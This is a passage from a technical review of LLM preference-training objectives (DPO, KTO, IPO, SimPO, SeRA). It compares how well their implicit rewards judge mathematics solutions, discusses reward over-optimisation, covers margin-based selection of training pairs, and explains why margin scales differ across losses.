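Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is simpler because it needs no reward. Neither KTO nor cross-entropy beat it when used alone, but both did when their rewards were used to weight the votes. Cross-entropy then had the best results of the four.

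### Dropping the reference model in mathematics

In RewardBench and RM-Bench, DPO models lost accuracy when their scores left out the reference model. In mathematics they did not. These are the accuracies with 64 solutions to choose from:

| Score | Mistral 7B's solutions | Llama 8B's solutions | Llama 70B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood before training | 18.4% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| DPO, log-ratio | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% |
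| DPO, likelihood only | 27.8% | 57.6% | 73.2% |
| DPO trained without a reference, likelihood only | 25.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% |

The first row is the untrained baseline that the two benchmark papers lacked, and it explains much of the result. The starting model's likelihood already worked moderately well for judging mathematics. Averaged over all nine combinations, it scored 6.7 points above chance, and the DPO model trained and scored without a reference was another 4.5 points higher. About 60% of that model's advantage over chance therefore existed before training.

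Yuan and colleagues explain it in a similar way. A good step tends to have a high probability under both models, so subtracting the reference term lowers its score, while the subtraction raises the score of a bad step that is improbable under both models. They add that this would be useful in reinforcement learning, where there is little point in further rewarding steps the model already gets right. However, it discards information when the score is used to choose among finished solutions.

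They also argue that if the reference model were uniform, its log-probability would be a constant and would cancel. But, as with SimPO's uniform reference, this holds only for steps of equal length. The experiment supports dropping the reference better than this theory does, though it covers only one starting model, which had already had preference training. Most DPO models also improved on RewardBench's Reasoning section without the reference.

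### A good judge can be a poor solver

Ranking the four losses by how well their rewards judge answers nearly reverses their ranking by how well the trained models write them, even though both the rewards and the answers come from the same probabilities. DPO's reward was the best at judging answers, but its model was the worst at solving problems, scoring 25.8% compared with 45.2% before training. Only KTO improved the model's problem solving, and its reward was the worst at judging answers.

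The result comes from only four models, and Yuan and colleagues presumably chose their settings to suit judging. They used a β of 0.05, which allows a model to move a long way from its reference. The result shows that a model can lose over 40% of its problem-solving accuracy and still be a useful judge of other models' solutions, but it doesn't show that DPO necessarily causes such a loss.

Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, though the paper does not test for it. The log-ratio can separate correct from incorrect solutions well even if both have lost probability to other text. Meng and colleagues saw a milder form of the same split in SimPO when they raised γ.

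All four models share the log-ratio, so the 20.8-point spread in problem solving must come from the losses and how they use the data. This fits the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, in which the type of loss also mattered more than the score. Judging responses and writing them may therefore require two separately trained models.

### Over-optimisation

A second reason not to treat the reward as a measure of quality is over-optimisation. A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, so pushing its score higher eventually makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked the gold score. The relationship between the amount of optimisation and the gold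 score had a different mathematical form for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, and in both cases its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model.

Direct alignment objectives are also prone to over-optimisation, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, reports it consistently with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and at different KL budgets (permitted distances from the reference). The researchers lacked the computing resources to test larger models. *SeRA* (2024), by Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that IPO is less prone to over-optimisation than the other losses, which would fit its finite target.

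Best-of-n can over-optimise an implicit reward too, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions, increasing the pool from 4 to 64 candidates reduced the accuracy of the chosen answers from 72.6% to 67.2% with KTO and from 70.6% to 67.2% with cross-entropy. Accuracy with DPO held steady, at 71.8% and 72.2%. Because the results vary by objective, a reward that works for a few samples needs a separate check before use on a large pool.

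### Choosing training pairs

Preference datasets contain mislabeled pairs and pairs in which the preferred response wins for a bad reason, such as length. Ko and colleagues' method, SeRA, uses the implicit reward to filter these out. It trains in three rounds, the first on all the pairs. Before each later round, it subtracts the rejected response's log-ratio from the preferred response's and keeps the 70% of pairs with the largest gaps. Pairs that the model ranks against their labels have negative gaps, so they are removed first.

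SeRA fills the remaining 30% with new pairs. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and SeRA pairs the one with the highest log-ratio with the one with the lowest. It then adds the pairs with the widest gaps to the dataset. In the third round, SeRA computes the reward by averaging the changes from the two previous rounds, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, to limit the influence of any one model's quirks.

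In SeRA, the pairs that a model already gets right can still be useful, even though DPO's gradient on them is small. After every round, SeRA replaces the reference model with the model just trained. This returns all the log-ratios to zero, so every remaining pair starts the next round with full weight.

With Claude 3 as the judge, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) had a win rate on AlpacaEval against the supervised starting model of 55.1% after DPO, 64.5% after several rounds of DPO and 74.2% after SeRA. Selection alone, without any new pairs, raised the win rate on HH-RLHF from 63.0% for repeated DPO to 65.4%, and on a summarisation dataset from 59.6% to 61.0%. When Ko and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels, SeRA won 66.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 57.9% for IPO and 48.6% for DPO.

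The gains were less consistent on Mistral-7B. With the same number of training pairs, SeRA had a win rate of 86.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 89.0% for repeated DPO. SeRA reached 92.7% only after Ko and colleagues added many more of the pairs it generated, about twice as many as the original dataset contained.

In TinyLlama models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, the log-ratio reward of preferred responses correlated with GPT-4's scores about equally well with and without SeRA's pair selection, but it correlated much less with length when SeRA selected the pairs. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores did not remove the correlation with length.

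This analysis compares rewards across prompts, but the level of a log-ratio is arbitrary for each prompt, so the correlation with GPT-4's scores is hard to interpret. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing the reward margin between two responses to the same prompt with the difference between their GPT-4 scores. The model trained on selected pairs again had the closest fit. However, GPT-4 also supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so a close fit partly means that the model learned GPT-4's preferences.

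Ko and colleagues did not publish such correlations for SimPO's reward, but they did run their selection with it. This gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 73.9%, compared with 62.3% for repeated SimPO. The average log-likelihood can evidently help to choose data, but these win rates don't show how closely it follows GPT-4's scores.

### Large margins or small ones?

Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 study of reward margins, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They start from two existing habits. Some researchers keep the pairs with a large explicit margin, the difference in an ordinary reward model's scores. Others keep the pairs with a small implicit margin, on the grounds that the model has most to learn from them. The two habits often disagree about the same pair, so Huang and colleagues combine them in one number, the alignment potential:

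|explicit margin| − |implicit margin|.

At DPO's optimum, the implicit margin equals the true reward difference, so the formula estimates how far the model still is from that optimum on a given pair. When SimPO was trained on the top 40% of its pairs by this measure, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were higher than with a random 40%, by 2.5 points for a Llama 3 model and 6.2 for a Gemma 2 model. Selecting pairs only for large explicit margins, or only for small implicit margins, also beat random selection, but by less. In a larger test, a Gemma model trained on 30,000 selected pairs did better than one trained on about 60,000 ordinary pairs.

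The absolute values are meant to catch bad labels. In one pair from SimPO's dataset, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 points higher. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and appear ideal for training. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

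Much of the apparent conflict with SeRA disappears once one asks what each margin is for. The following pairs are invented, and the table ignores the different formulas that the two methods use for the implicit margin:

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | SeRA | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and already learned | 4 | 4 | Keep | 0 |
| Clear but not yet learned | 4 | 0.5 | Probably drop | 3.5 |
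| Model contradicts the label | 4 | −4 | Drop | 0 |
| Close call | 0.5 | 0.5 | Probably drop | 0 |

SeRA has no other information about whether a label is right, so it treats a large implicit margin as evidence that it is. Huang and colleagues get that evidence from a reward model, so they can use the implicit margin to measure what remains to be learned. Both methods reject pairs where the model strongly contradicts the label, but they treat pairs where it strongly agrees differently. Neither paper tests the other's rule in its own setting.

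SeRA measures margins after a round of training, when the log-ratio reflects preferences. Huang and colleagues instead measure them before training, when every log-ratio is zero, so they substitute SimPO's formula. The quantity they call an implicit reward is therefore β times a response's average log-likelihood under a model not yet trained on these pairs. A small margin means only that the two responses have similar average log-likelihoods. They prove that training on the pairs with the widest remaining gap takes less than half as many steps as random sampling. This theorem applies to the log-ratio and the signed gap to a known true reward, so it lends the practical method some plausibility but does not cover it.

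### Margin sizes across losses

Selecting pairs by margin works only if the margins are in the same units. Within one trained model they are. Across losses they are not, because each loss pushes the margin towards a different place. Ko and colleagues' settings for TinyLlama provide an example. Their version of SLiC-HF includes a reference model, so all three losses below act on the same log-ratio gap, before any multiplication by β:

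| Loss | β | Gap at which the loss stops widening a pair |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 0.2 | 5 |
| DPO | 0.2 | Never |

A rule that kept every pair with a gap above 3 might keep most of a DPO model's pairs but would keep almost none of a well-fitted IPO model's, because the IPO loss penalises any gap beyond 0.5. The smaller gaps would not mean that the IPO model was less certain about which response is better.

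Multiplying by β doesn't put the losses on one scale, because IPO's target is then 0.5 and SLiC-HF's is 1. In the framework of Sun and colleagues, Distill DPO's target also includes a constant that the developer chooses, so its margins have no fixed scale.

In a SimPO model with β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, a reward margin of 1 means that the average log-likelihoods of the two responses differ by 0.4. This reward margin is below the target margin γ, so under SimPO's loss the preferred response has only a 40% chance of winning. The same reward margin corresponds to a 73% chance under DPO's loss and is twice the target under IPO.

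Even two DPO models can have rewards on different scales. Ko and colleagues set β to 0.2 for TinyLlama and 0.01 for Mistral, so a log-ratio gap of 10 is a reward margin of 2 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these margins correspond to an 88% preference and a near tie.

The alignment potential has this difficulty because it subtracts a margin in one unit from a margin in another. Suppose one pair has an explicit margin of 4 and a difference in average log-likelihood of 1, and another has 2 and 0.1. The first pair scores higher when β = 1 (3.0 against 1.9), but the second scores higher when β = 2.5 (1.75 against 1.5). As β approaches zero, the measure ranks pairs by the explicit margin alone, and as β grows, it ranks them by the implicit one. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune β as a limitation.

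All of this changes the ranking of pairs by margin much less than it changes the margins themselves. SeRA keeps a fixed share of pairs instead of applying a threshold, so β has no effect on which pairs it selects. Ko and colleagues compared the selections that DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF produced, and the overlap figures imply that any two had at least 85% of their pairs in common. Two random selections of that size would share 70%. So mostly the same pairs are clearest under all three losses, even though the margins for those pairs may differ by a factor of ten or more.
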